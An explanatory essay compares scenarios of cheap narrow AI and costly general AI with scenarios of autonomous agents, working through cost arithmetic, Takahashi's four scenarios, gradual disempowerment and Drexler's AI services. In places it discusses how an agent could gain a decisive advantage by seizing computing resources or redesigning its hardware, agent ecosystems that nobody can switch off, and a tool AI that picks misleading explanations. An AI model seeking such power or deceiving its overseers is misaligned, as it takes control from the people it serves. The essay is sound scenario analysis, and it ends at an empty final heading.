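# Scenarios of widespread narrow AI and costly general AI, compared with scenarios of autonomous AI agents

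## The two pictures and what separates them

Long-term scenarios of artificial intelligence (AI) differ most in what happens to general AI, a system that can do most kinds of cognitive work, including work its makers never specifically prepared it for. In a costly-general scenario, narrow AI is cheap and widespread, while general AI stays too expensive for most uses. In an agency scenario, general AI acts on its own and does much or most of the work.

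A hospital can illustrate both scenarios. In the scenario with widespread narrow AI and costly general AI, separate programs read X-rays, turn consultations into notes and schedule operations, each for a few cents per use. A general system could take a case from referral letter to treatment plan, but a single run costs more than a specialist's pay for an afternoon, so the hospital buys only a few runs a year, for patients nobody can diagnose. In the scenario with autonomous agents, several hundred copies of a general system work at the hospital at any moment. They admit patients, order tests, settle bills with insurers' systems and rewrite the scheduling software when it hinders their work. Doctors operate, examine patients and review the cases the system refers to them.

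Published scenarios resemble these sketches but don't match them exactly. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models a "Tool World" of narrow systems that make people more productive and an "Agent World" of systems that do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a scenario named "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits and small, cheap models on local machines become the norm. *AI 2027*, a narrative from 2025, is the best-known scenario of autonomous AI agents.

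### Narrow or general, tool or agent

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or family of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. "Narrow" refers only to the range of tasks, so a narrow system can still be important. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee counted AI as transformative once it replaces people in half or more of economically useful work. They allowed that many narrow systems together could do that, as in the AI services that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed.

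Tool AI assists a person, who keeps the decisions and the actions. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions without anyone telling it each one. It is tempting to run the two distinctions together, as if narrow systems were always tools and general ones always agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, kept them apart by grading real systems on separate scales from 0 to 5:

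| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chat program | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model with access to software tools | 3 | 3 |

The Waymo car drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, advise and write code, but it did nothing until a person typed a request, and a person had to act on its output. The car therefore ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and below it on generality. This reversal matters more than the exact grades, which are the two authors' judgement of systems that are now old.

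Scales of this kind also imply that generality comes in degrees, which is disputed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's definitions, contrasts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that has only two classes, "narrow" and "general". Degrees are more useful for questions of cost, because a system that covers a third of an office's work may be affordable long before one that covers all of it.

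Autonomy depends on the set-up as much as on the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools and environment its operators give it. A company that has bought a general assistant may therefore need only some software and a few permissions to turn it into an agent. The costly-general scenario usually combines narrowness with human control, and the agency scenario combines generality with autonomy, but other combinations are possible. For example, there could be cheap general assistants that never act alone, or large numbers of narrow machines that act autonomously.

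### Why general AI might be scarce

If general AI does only a tiny share of the world's work in 2040, that could be because nobody can build it, because it costs too much to run, or because its owners or a government withhold it.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes an upper-bound scenario of the "cannot be built" kind, in which the machines people design stay below human level and never become able to operate without instructions. He finds no physical law that forbids human-level machines, but leaves open whether anyone can develop them "at a realistic cost", which refers to the cost of development, not of use. CFG's Plateau also rests on a technical barrier. In Sytsma's Tool World, by contrast, society withholds general AI by restricting AI to assistive tools. Neither is a costly-general scenario in the strict sense, where the system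 works and anyone may buy it, but hardly anyone finds it worth the money.

The explanations lead to different outcomes if the cost of running AI falls, say, tenfold. If nobody can build general AI, narrow systems become even cheaper, but people still do the work that only a general system could do, however much they would pay to automate it. If general AI was merely too expensive, its use spreads, first to tasks where human time costs most and then to lower-paid work, so a costly-general scenario of this sort is temporary. If general AI is withheld, outsiders notice little. The holders may use it more themselves, and they give up more by restricting it, but access changes only when somebody changes the rule or gets around it. One way around it is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download and run. Once such a model comes close to the frontier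 models, the most capable at the time, restricting the frontier models achieves much less.

These cases are harder to tell apart from outside than the clean division suggests. An owner can withhold a model by setting a price buyers can't afford, and an owner short of computer chips may ration access and cite safety as the reason. Knowing what a run costs the owner would help distinguish the cases, but buyers rarely see that figure.

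### Training cost and running cost

Training cost is what a developer spends once to create a model. Running cost, also called inference cost, is what someone spends each time the model does a job. Running cost is the better guide to whether general AI will stay expensive to use, though arguments that it will are often based on training cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train and does 100 billion jobs, training adds one cent to the cost of each. High training costs limit how many organisations can make such a model, and so who controls it, far more than they limit how many people can use it.

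Developers can also spend more on training in order to spend less on running. Running cost rises with the number of parameters, and a small model that trains on more text can match a larger one. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) works through the case of a model with 7 billion parameters that trains long enough to equal one with 13 billion: it costs more up front, and the extra expense pays for itself after enough requests. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the real example of Meta's Llama 3, whose version with 8 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is some 1,875 tokens per parameter, beyond the point at which more text was the best use of the training budget alone. The break-even volume is

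Q* = (extra training cost) ÷ (saving per token in use).

If the longer training costs an extra $10 million and saves $1 per million tokens of output, the developer recovers the extra cost after 10 trillion tokens. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to spend more on training in order to reduce running costs.

Developers have good reason to cut the cost of running language models. By 2025, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the total running cost had become comparable to the initial cost of training, and in some cases exceeded it.

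A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per job, though. An agent that plans, tries things and corrects itself can use many tokens on one job, and a weak model may need many attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected cost of a correct answer, with a human expert stepping in wherever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about a four-hundredth as much as OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. For problems from a hard mathematics competition, the small model cost $15.33 and o1 cost $2.85. Those models date from 2024 and the dollar figures are long out of date, but the reversal still shows why "expensive" has to refer to the cost of a finished piece of work.

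### A tool and an agent on the same task

If a person does a task in an hour for $50, and a narrow tool can do 60 percent of it for $0.10, the person can do the rest in 24 minutes for $20. The total is then $20.10.

A general agent attempts the whole task at $15 a try. Somebody must check each result, which takes six minutes and costs $5, and half of the tries succeed. On average it takes two tries to get a success, so

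cost per success = (price of a try + checking) ÷ success rate = ($15 + $5) ÷ 0.5 = $40.

The tool is the better buy by a wide margin. Then the price of running the agent falls, and nothing else changes:

| Price of one try | Agent's cost per success | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| $15.00 | $40.00 | Tool and person |
| $5.05 | $20.10 | Neither |
| $3.00 | $16.00 | Agent |
| $0.00 | $10.00 | Agent |

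Economists apply the same rule to whole economies. In the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), each task goes to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. The switch is sudden for any one task, and an economy shifts gradually only because its tasks have different break-even points. The formula also covers tasks that no system can do. Erol and colleagues note that a success rate of zero makes the cost of a correct answer infinite, so no price cut helps.

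In the bottom row of the table, an agent that is free to run still costs $10 per success, all of it for checking. If each check took a little over twelve minutes instead of six, a free agent with the same success rate would cost more than the tool, and general AI would go unused even though computing was free. Reliability alone also saves little. At $15 a try, an agent that never failed would cost $20 per success including the check, ten cents less than the tool.

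Checking is a large expense in practice, at least for long professional tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real office work, priced an average task at $361 of an expert's time and the review of a model's attempt at $86. Counting only the cost of running the model, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. When an expert reviewed each attempt and tried again until one was good enough, it was 1.63 times cheaper. Much better models have appeared since, but with the review at $86, even a free and flawless one would be only about four times cheaper. The 1.63 estimate probably understates the savings, because an attempt counted as a success only if it beat the human version, and because reviewers get faster with practice. However, it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the savings. Other kinds of work need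 much less checking. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image editing, allows 20 seconds of inspection at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents a picture.

The cost of checking also changes as models improve. In a mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026), a worker who knows the AI's error rate saves the same number of additional minutes each time that rate falls tenfold, until errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, but the damage takes ten hours to undo if the error slips through. Checking then stops saving time once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. Establishing that an AI is that good takes 352 audited drafts with no failures. So the $10 floor could vanish quickly where mistakes do little damage and last a long time where they do a lot.

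The weak point in the arithmetic above is the assumption that each try is independent. An agent that fails because the task is beyond it will fail again. If the person gives the agent one try at $3 and does the hour's work by hand when it fails, the expected cost is $3 + $5 + $25 = $33, so the tool is cheaper after all. If the person falls back on the tool instead, the expected cost is $18.05, which is less than using the tool alone. Many buyers may choose mixed arrangements like that one, which don't fit neatly into either picture.

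### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future, unlike a forecast, which states what is likely. Climate researchers have long used the term this way. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible state of the world, with no likelihood assigned. AI scenario reports mostly follow this usage. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents its five scenarios as a way to find policies that work under a range of conditions. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each one seriously on its own terms.

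Gruetzemacher and colleagues, on the other hand, collected forecasts by asking people at AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do 90 percent of the tasks that humans are paid for. The median answer gave a 50 percent chance within 25 years for a collection of narrow systems and within 32.5 years for a single broad one. Later events can prove such forecasts wrong, and the answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a later survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They advise planners to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios, and to prepare for plausible and consequential futures even when there is no agreement on how likely they are.

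The premises of a scenario can be scored that way, even though the scenario itself can't. For example, if a scenario requires general AI to cost more than human labour, that premise can be checked against prices. Each added step makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, and readers easily overlook the drop in probability. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about one in three.

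## Takahashi's four scenarios and the limits that lead to them

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, presented his scenarios at a Japanese AI conference in June 2018, and an English translation followed in 2023. Takahashi gives neither dates nor probabilities. He lists the technical, physical and political limits that AI might run into, and works out which future follows if a given limit holds. The upper-bound scenario, in which machines stay below human level, is one of four:

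| Scenario | What machines become | What stops them going further |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | Sub-human systems that need human instructions | A basic limit on what people can design |
| Ecosystem | Many autonomous agents that depend on one another | Limits on performance that bite before any agent can dominate |
| Multipolar | Several very powerful agents, none of them dominant | Treaties, politics or rivalry among the agents |
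| Singleton | One superintelligence that nobody can oppose | Nothing |

In this scheme, an agent needs a decisive strategic advantage to dominate. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Takahashi defines it more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make.

He also assumes that, given enough resources, people will build anything that physics allows, that somebody will build whatever repays a rational investment, and that inventions eventually spread to everyone. The last assumption all but rules out a world where a company or government withholds general AI for good. But people may never build a machine that is possible but doesn't repay the investment, and that possibility matters at the first branch.

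### The first branch

The upper-bound scenario differs from the other three in autonomy. Takahashi links autonomy closely to versatility, because a machine can run unattended only if it can handle exceptions and changes in its surroundings. People who expect machines to stay below human level usually believe that some insurmountable obstacle prevents human-like versatility. Takahashi replies, on materialist grounds, that a system that computed exactly what the brain's connections compute would have the brain's abilities, so no law of physics rules out such versatility.

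Takahashi concedes that this answer depends on the premise that thinking is only computation, and that it gives engineers no guidance on how to build a human-level machine. Nobody had established which further inventions such a machine would require or how much the research would cost, and researchers still disagreed about how far versatility depends on having a body and learning from an environment.

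People might also get past this branch by designing a machine below human level that improves its own structure. How hard that is depends on whether a mind can be divided into modules. Suppose a design has ten parts and each part has ten possible versions. If every part affects every other, the machine has to search 10 billion complete designs. If it can test each part separately, it has to try only 100 versions. Takahashi notes that nobody had shown that a human-level mind can have a modular design, or that the brain has one.

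The upper-bound scenario therefore requires both routes to fail, and a route can fail just because it costs too much. Takahashi never estimates that cost. He also means the cost of development, not of use, so his scheme doesn't treat the costly-general scenario separately. Developers have since built general agents that work for long stretches without instructions, so the price of using them is now the more pressing question. Measured prices are better evidence about this than any argument from 2018.

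### The energy argument

Takahashi backs up the claim about physics by comparing brains and computers on energy. By his estimate a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so each calculation uses

10 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat a conventional computer must give off each time it erases one bit of information. It equals k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

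An arithmetic operation loses more than one bit. For numbers with N bits of precision, Takahashi puts the loss at N bits in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one. With N = 10 and logarithms to base 2, the realistic loss is about 33 bits:

33 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

Takahashi gives the minimum energy as 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about ten times what his inputs yield. By his figure, the brain uses 1,000 times the minimum. Correcting the error raises this to 10,000 times, which strengthens his argument because it leaves even more room for a machine that computes as much as a brain on the same power.

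The correction does weaken Takahashi's further remark that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. At the corrected minimum, a million brains' worth of computing takes about one kilowatt, less than an electric kettle. Actual computers need far more than the minimum because of how they are engineered. Takahashi cites 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a single switching event in a modern chip, about 3,500 times the limit for one bit, and an arithmetic operation involves many such events. Quantum and other reversible computers could in principle get below the limit, though he doesn't give a date for them.

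The next table shows the electricity cost of running one brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶ operations a second, for an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The third row assumes 1,000 switching events per operation, and the last assumes a very inefficient machine.

| Energy per operation | Power | Electricity for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁹ joules (corrected minimum) | 1 milliwatt | Practically nothing |
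| 10⁻¹⁵ joules (the brain) | 10 watts | $0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 100 watts | $0.01 |
| 10⁻⁹ joules | 10 megawatts | $1,000 |

Every row is physically possible. In the first three, electricity would be cheap enough to use general AI for any job, while in the last it would cost so much that only a few buyers would ever run it. The electricity cost excludes chips, buildings and the developer's research. The figure of 10¹⁶ is also an estimate of what a brain does, and a program might need far more or far fewer operations to reach the same answer. The energy argument removes one reason for thinking that general AI must stay expensive, but it isn't enough to predict the price.

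### Why autonomy would spread

Takahashi expects machines with advanced autonomy to spread to virtually every domain of society soon after they are developed. He measures the usefulness of an automated machine by how long it can act without human direction, and concludes that people will keep buying more autonomy as long as the technical and economic costs are reasonable. In a later paper, *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, he makes the same point by noting that cruise control saves the driver some pedal work, but a car that needs only a destination is worth much more.

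This measure counts the instructions people give beforehand but not the checking they do afterwards. An agent might need one sentence of instruction and then an hour of checking. Agents that need little instruction should therefore spread first to work where mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, and may stall elsewhere.

Liability can also stall the adoption of AI. Takahashi gives the example of Mycin, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to plan antibiotic treatment for blood infections. It was right 65 percent of the time, which was better than doctors who didn't specialise in bacterial infections but worse than specialists, who managed 80 percent. Takahashi says Mycin never went into practical use because it could not take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. This was an ethical and legal problem, so a lower price would not have solved it.

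Robots have had more success in laboratories. One at the University of Liverpool ran 700 experiments in seven days, searched reaction conditions about 1,000 times as fast as a human scientist, and found a better photocatalyst. On Takahashi's scale for scientific AI, which runs from 0 (a calculator) to 6 (a system that chooses its own research aims), such robots reach only level 2 because people still tell them what to look for and how to score the results. He expects AI at this level to spread widely through research and manufacturing, at a speed that depends partly on whether skilled technicians agree to share their know-how.

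The later paper also treats autonomy as independent of performance. Level 6 could include an artificial cell with very simple symbol processing as well as a superintelligence. This is in some tension with the 2018 argument that autonomy depends on versatility, but more consistent with the self-driving car, which acts alone within a single task. If autonomy doesn't require general ability, it can spread while general AI is still expensive.

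### The later branches

The ecosystem scenario differs from the two more extreme ones on whether any agent could gain a decisive advantage. Takahashi thinks an agent could gain one either by taking control of most of the world's computing resources or by repeatedly redesigning its own hardware until nobody could catch up.

Redesigning hardware takes time because new physical effects have to be studied by experiment, and an experiment runs only as fast as the process being studied. Simulation is often no faster. To find out something new about a material, a computer has to model it in finer detail than the effect of interest, which usually takes longer than observing the real material.

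An agent that wants to dominate its rivals has to predict what they will do, and taking over more computing resources may help only a little, because the computation needed often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If predicting each further step takes ten times the computing power, an agent with 1,000 times its rival's power can predict only three steps further. Distance would also slow down a mind spread over the planet. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, so such a mind would wait more than 130 milliseconds for an answer from its far side, while a human brain responds in about 100 by Takahashi's figure. The agent could station copies of itself everywhere, but the copies would have to agree with one another, and results from computer science show limits on how quickly a distributed system can guarantee agreement.

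*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such limits hold for long. It notes that AI systems can copy their abilities onto more hardware, which people can't do with their brains, so differences between systems may compound until one dominates. Diminishing returns to computing power slow this down but don't prevent it. In the example above, an agent whose computing power doubled every year relative to its rivals would gain another step of foresight roughly every three years and four months. Takahashi also allows that an agent with a lucky lead might make it permanent before the others catch up.

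If a decisive advantage is possible, the scenario depends finally on whether somebody prevents it. Autonomous agents tend to acquire computers and sensors, because better predictions help with almost any goal. Takahashi suggests that the multipolar scenario may depend on whether designers can limit that tendency. Treaties could also hold back development. The multipolar world remains unstable, since a shift in power or an act of terrorism could still produce a singleton. He allows that it could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, which differs from other ecosystems only in that one member might still gain a decisive advantage.

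### An ecosystem that nobody can switch off

In his 2018 abstract, Takahashi called the ecosystem scenario "ecological" and described its agents as mutually dependent and practically unstoppable. They need not be very clever. The English paper allows for ecosystems of sub-human, human-level and superhuman agents. The sub-human version is the closest of all his scenarios to a world where AI is cheap and narrow but still acts on its own.

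Takahashi argues that too much depends on such an ecosystem for people to shut it down, as with the internet or the power grid. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might rely on a supplier's delivery agent, which relies on a traffic agent that the city runs. The city could switch its agent off at any moment, and none of the programs would resist. But deliveries would stop, and the city would have no replacement because the dispatchers who used to direct deliveries by hand have since found other jobs.

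He adds that if the agents or the connections between them are complex enough, nobody can predict what the whole system will do. Many separate agents offer some protection. Humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that fail in different ways, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also points out. But thousands of agents running on the same two or three models would tend to fail together, however many companies operated them.

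Still, people may be able to steer a system that they can't switch off. Governments couldn't do without electricity, yet they regulate how companies generate it and what they charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and every realistic means of getting it back must be gone for good. Dependence alone doesn't meet that test, so the ecosystem scenario needs some further mechanism to lead to a loss of control.

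### Losing control without a dominant agent

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe such a mechanism in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to run. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. As AI takes over labour and thinking, that reason weakens, and so does the influence of votes and consumer choices. This can happen without an AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in capabilities.

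Carlsmith (2022) had already written, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that the danger is humans ending up without power, whether they lose it to one system or many. The systems he describes seek power, however, while those Kulveit and colleagues describe need only be useful enough for people to keep handing work to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument that people lose influence as AI becomes more capable than human experts across many connected domains. An ecosystem of sub-human AI systems would not reach that level, but a large collection of narrow systems might if each outdid the people it replaced. Eric Drexler's work raises the question of how far combined services amount to general ability. If narrow tools leave a good part of most jobs to people, and general AI costs too much to do the rest, firms still need workers and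 states still need their taxes. That would protect people for as long as general AI stayed so expensive.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of the mechanism but disputes the outcome. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. People with money would also decide, as customers, which AI-made culture succeeds. He therefore expects most people to lose influence to a small group of owners and officials. He thinks that group would lose power too only if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users didn't share. Otherwise a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers would foresee the danger and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that everybody losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme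 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The weak point in this reply is its assumption that whoever owns something controls it. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king decides almost nothing. An owner whose AI makes every investment and drafts every instruction could end up in a similar position. The example supports this only partly, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and deposition, and less of it through slow, unnoticed drift.

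Davidson also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help. The ecosystem scenario is a problem for this argument, because by the time the city in the example above understands what is wrong with its traffic agent, it may have lost the staff who could replace it. Waiting helps only if understanding grows faster than the difficulty of withdrawing the agent, and a city that wants to wait safely should keep some dispatchers' skills current.

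Jedlička objects to gradual scenarios in general because, in his view, they contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, different paths in different countries, and upheavals that begin because people anticipate powerful AI, perhaps before it arrives. He doesn't discuss Takahashi, but the criticism applies to the claim that autonomy spreads to nearly every domain because it benefits those who adopt it. Mycin offered benefits too, at least on paper, but doctors didn't use it. However, opponents would have to keep winning in many places, while a firm can gain immediately by delegating more than its competitors. Jedlička makes a good case that the transition will be turbulent, but a weaker case that its outcome will differ from the one in these scenarios.

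### Later uses of the scenarios

In his work on science, Takahashi refers readers back to the scenarios when he discusses level 6, at which a system chooses its own research aims. Such a system might choose to improve its own hardware, the step that could lead from an ecosystem to a singleton.

Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper from January 2026, sorts three of the four scenarios by Aristotle's classification of governments, which asks how many rule and for whose benefit:

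| Scenario | Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

Inoue traces the ecosystem idea to a 2017 interview with the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. She considers it the most desirable of the three because its AI systems would depend on one another. Even a selfish system would have reason to keep the network stable, since a collapse would hinder its own goals.

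Under that reasoning, people are protected only if the AI systems depend on them. If people need the agents but the agents need only each other and electricity, the agents can keep the network stable without doing anything for people. Kulveit and colleagues fear this one-sided dependence. The network would then look like an oligarchy to the people outside it, even if it looked like a polity to the agents inside. Inoue's classification needs an account of what people would still contribute. The most obvious candidate is their labour, which keeps its value only while machines can't do the same work more cheaply.

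Inoue leaves out the upper-bound scenario, arguing that nearly all conceivable situations converge on the other three. This omission is reasonable for a paper about superintelligence, but it excludes the only one of Takahashi's scenarios in which machines never act without human instructions.

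## Drexler's AI services and the case for general agents

Takahashi tied autonomy closely to versatility, so he expected machines with broad abilities to also act on their own. Eric Drexler separated the two in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described a future in which AI can do any intellectual task, eventually far better than people, but no single system is both general and pursuing its own goals. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything a system does for a user, such as translating a page or designing an engine part. The services are comprehensive when they cover every kind of task, including making new services.

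### From automated research to comprehensive services

Drexler assumes that AI can gradually automate every human task. AI development consists of human tasks, so AI can gradually automate that too. By 2017, researchers were using AI to search for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Earlier writers usually imagined this feedback inside one agent that rewrites its own program. Drexler places it in the research process as a whole, where no program has to modify itself. One program proposes designs, another trains them, a third tests the results, and the resulting product stays the same until the developers release the next version.

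Suppose a hospital wants software that spots a rare bone disease. One service turns the request into a specification and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, train candidates and test them, and another monitors the finished program and collects complaints. The program itself only reads X-rays, so it can't build AI and doesn't need to.

Keeping development separate from use has practical advantages. Developers can use far more computing power to build a product than the product needs to run. They can also pool experience, as when every car benefits from the millions of miles its fleet drives in a day. A product that doesn't change after delivery is also easier to test beforehand.

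Drexler also thinks that broad knowledge does not make a system an agent. A perfect translation system would need to know a lot about chemistry, history and psychology, but its only task would be to translate. Training it for quality and speed would discourage computation for any other purpose.

Some customers will want systems that act over many steps, and the development services can build those too, so agents are one class of product among others. The kind of agent Drexler considers unnecessary is a single autonomous one that has general abilities and keeps improving itself. A general assistant that carries out a bounded job and then stops could count as a service, which matters a good deal for judging his prediction today.

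### General ability without a general system

Companies already combine narrow abilities into broad ones. A chemical manufacturer needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff, and would gain little from one employee who did all four jobs. The managers who coordinate them need only part of what each specialist knows. Drexler found a similar division of labour inside a translation system from 2017. It contained thousands of small "expert" networks, and a managing component picked a few for each fragment of a sentence. This design increased the system's capacity up to a thousandfold with little extra computation.

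A large collection of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services by lists of numbers, called vectors, and training the descriptions so that a task and a suitable service point in nearly the same direction. A common measure of this is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of the vector. Imagine that the three entries stand for vision, language and planning. Describing an X-ray in words might be (4, 3, 0), a captioning service (3, 4, 0) and a route planner (0, 0, 5). The task's similarity to the captioning service is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the route planner is zero, so the task goes to the captioning service. Real vectors have far more entries, without such convenient meanings. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already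 using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

If no existing service is close enough, a development service makes a new one. The first use is slow and expensive, but later uses are cheap. The main difference from the costly-general scenario is that somebody orders a service for the work the existing tools don't do, instead of leaving it to people. In Drexler's future, narrow products therefore lead to as much automation as general AI would.

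Whether new services fill the gaps depends on what they cost to develop. If a general agent does an unusual job for $15, and a specialised service does it for $0.10 but costs $50,000 to develop, the service pays for itself after about 3,360 jobs. If automation cuts the development cost to $500, 34 jobs are enough. Nobody would develop a service for a job that comes up once. A general system therefore has its clearest advantage in rare work, and much professional work consists of cases that are each a little unusual.

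### Computing power for human-level work

Drexler didn't expect the cost of computing to keep human-level AI scarce. He took as his reference a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which cost $150,000 in 2017, and compared it with the brain on tasks that both can do:

R = (share of the brain the task would need) ÷ (share of the machine it needs).

If a task would occupy a thousandth of the brain but only a hundred-thousandth of the machine, then R is 100, and the machine has about 100 times the brain's capacity.

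| Task | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 10 images a second | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |

Drexler took the machine's shares from published systems and used his own judgement for the brain's. For images, he reasoned that the visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain and that this task might need a hundredth of it. He concluded that the machine probably has at least ten times the brain's basic capacity.

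Estimates that count the brain's operations directly put the machine's capacity much lower relative to a brain's. By Takahashi's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same machine has a tenth of a brain's capacity. Sandberg and Bostrom, whom Drexler cites, got values from one brain's capacity down to one ten-millionth of it, depending on how much biological detail a computer has to copy.

These differences are large enough to decide between the two pictures of the future. If the machine runs nonstop for three years, the hardware costs $5.71 an hour. One brain's worth of computing then costs:

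| R | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.006 |
| 100 | $0.06 |
| 10 | $0.57 |
| 0.1 (Takahashi's figure for the brain) | $57 |
| 0.001 (simulating individual neurons) | $5,710 |

At 2017 prices, general AI would have been too expensive for most uses only in the cases near the bottom of the table. Drexler adds that high training costs would make little difference because they would be spread over many copies.

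His calculation assumes that suitable and efficient software exists. The three tasks may also make the machine look more capable than it is, since he could only choose tasks that computers had already mastered.

### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute over whether AI needs to act had begun years earlier. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that doesn't act at all. He was explaining why he wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give very powerful AI goals that suit humanity. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

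Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as both starting by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky's tool may therefore be a single system with general abilities, as long as it never acts, whereas Drexler's services may act within their own tasks.

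Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all software can run that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that most software acts without asking for human approval. Getting approval usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix on its own, and a trading program places orders within microseconds.

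He also disputed the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone. A chess program can display its best move, but it found that move by searching an enormous number of positions. A medical planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human could check whether the protein folds as predicted. The planner's designers could require explanations that people understand, but it would then have to choose among explanations too. If it scores them by the results they lead to, a false explanation can score higher than a true one. This is a strong objection to treating human approval as a guarantee of safety, although people can check many answers, such as a route or a mathematical proof, without understanding how the program found them.

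Karnofsky had also anticipated the objection that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and openly recommend collecting more. Another objection he anticipated was that self-improving software must be an agent. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a new tool.

Some people had also told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to bother with the institute's safety theories, and that the world would need security measures to stop them. His answer is a fair criticism of the institute, but not a reason to think developers will stick to tools.

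The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI is itself one of its owner's resources, so when the owner asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may well be to let the AI act. The owner can refuse, but refusing is harder for a company whose competitors get the same advice.

### Branwen's case for agents

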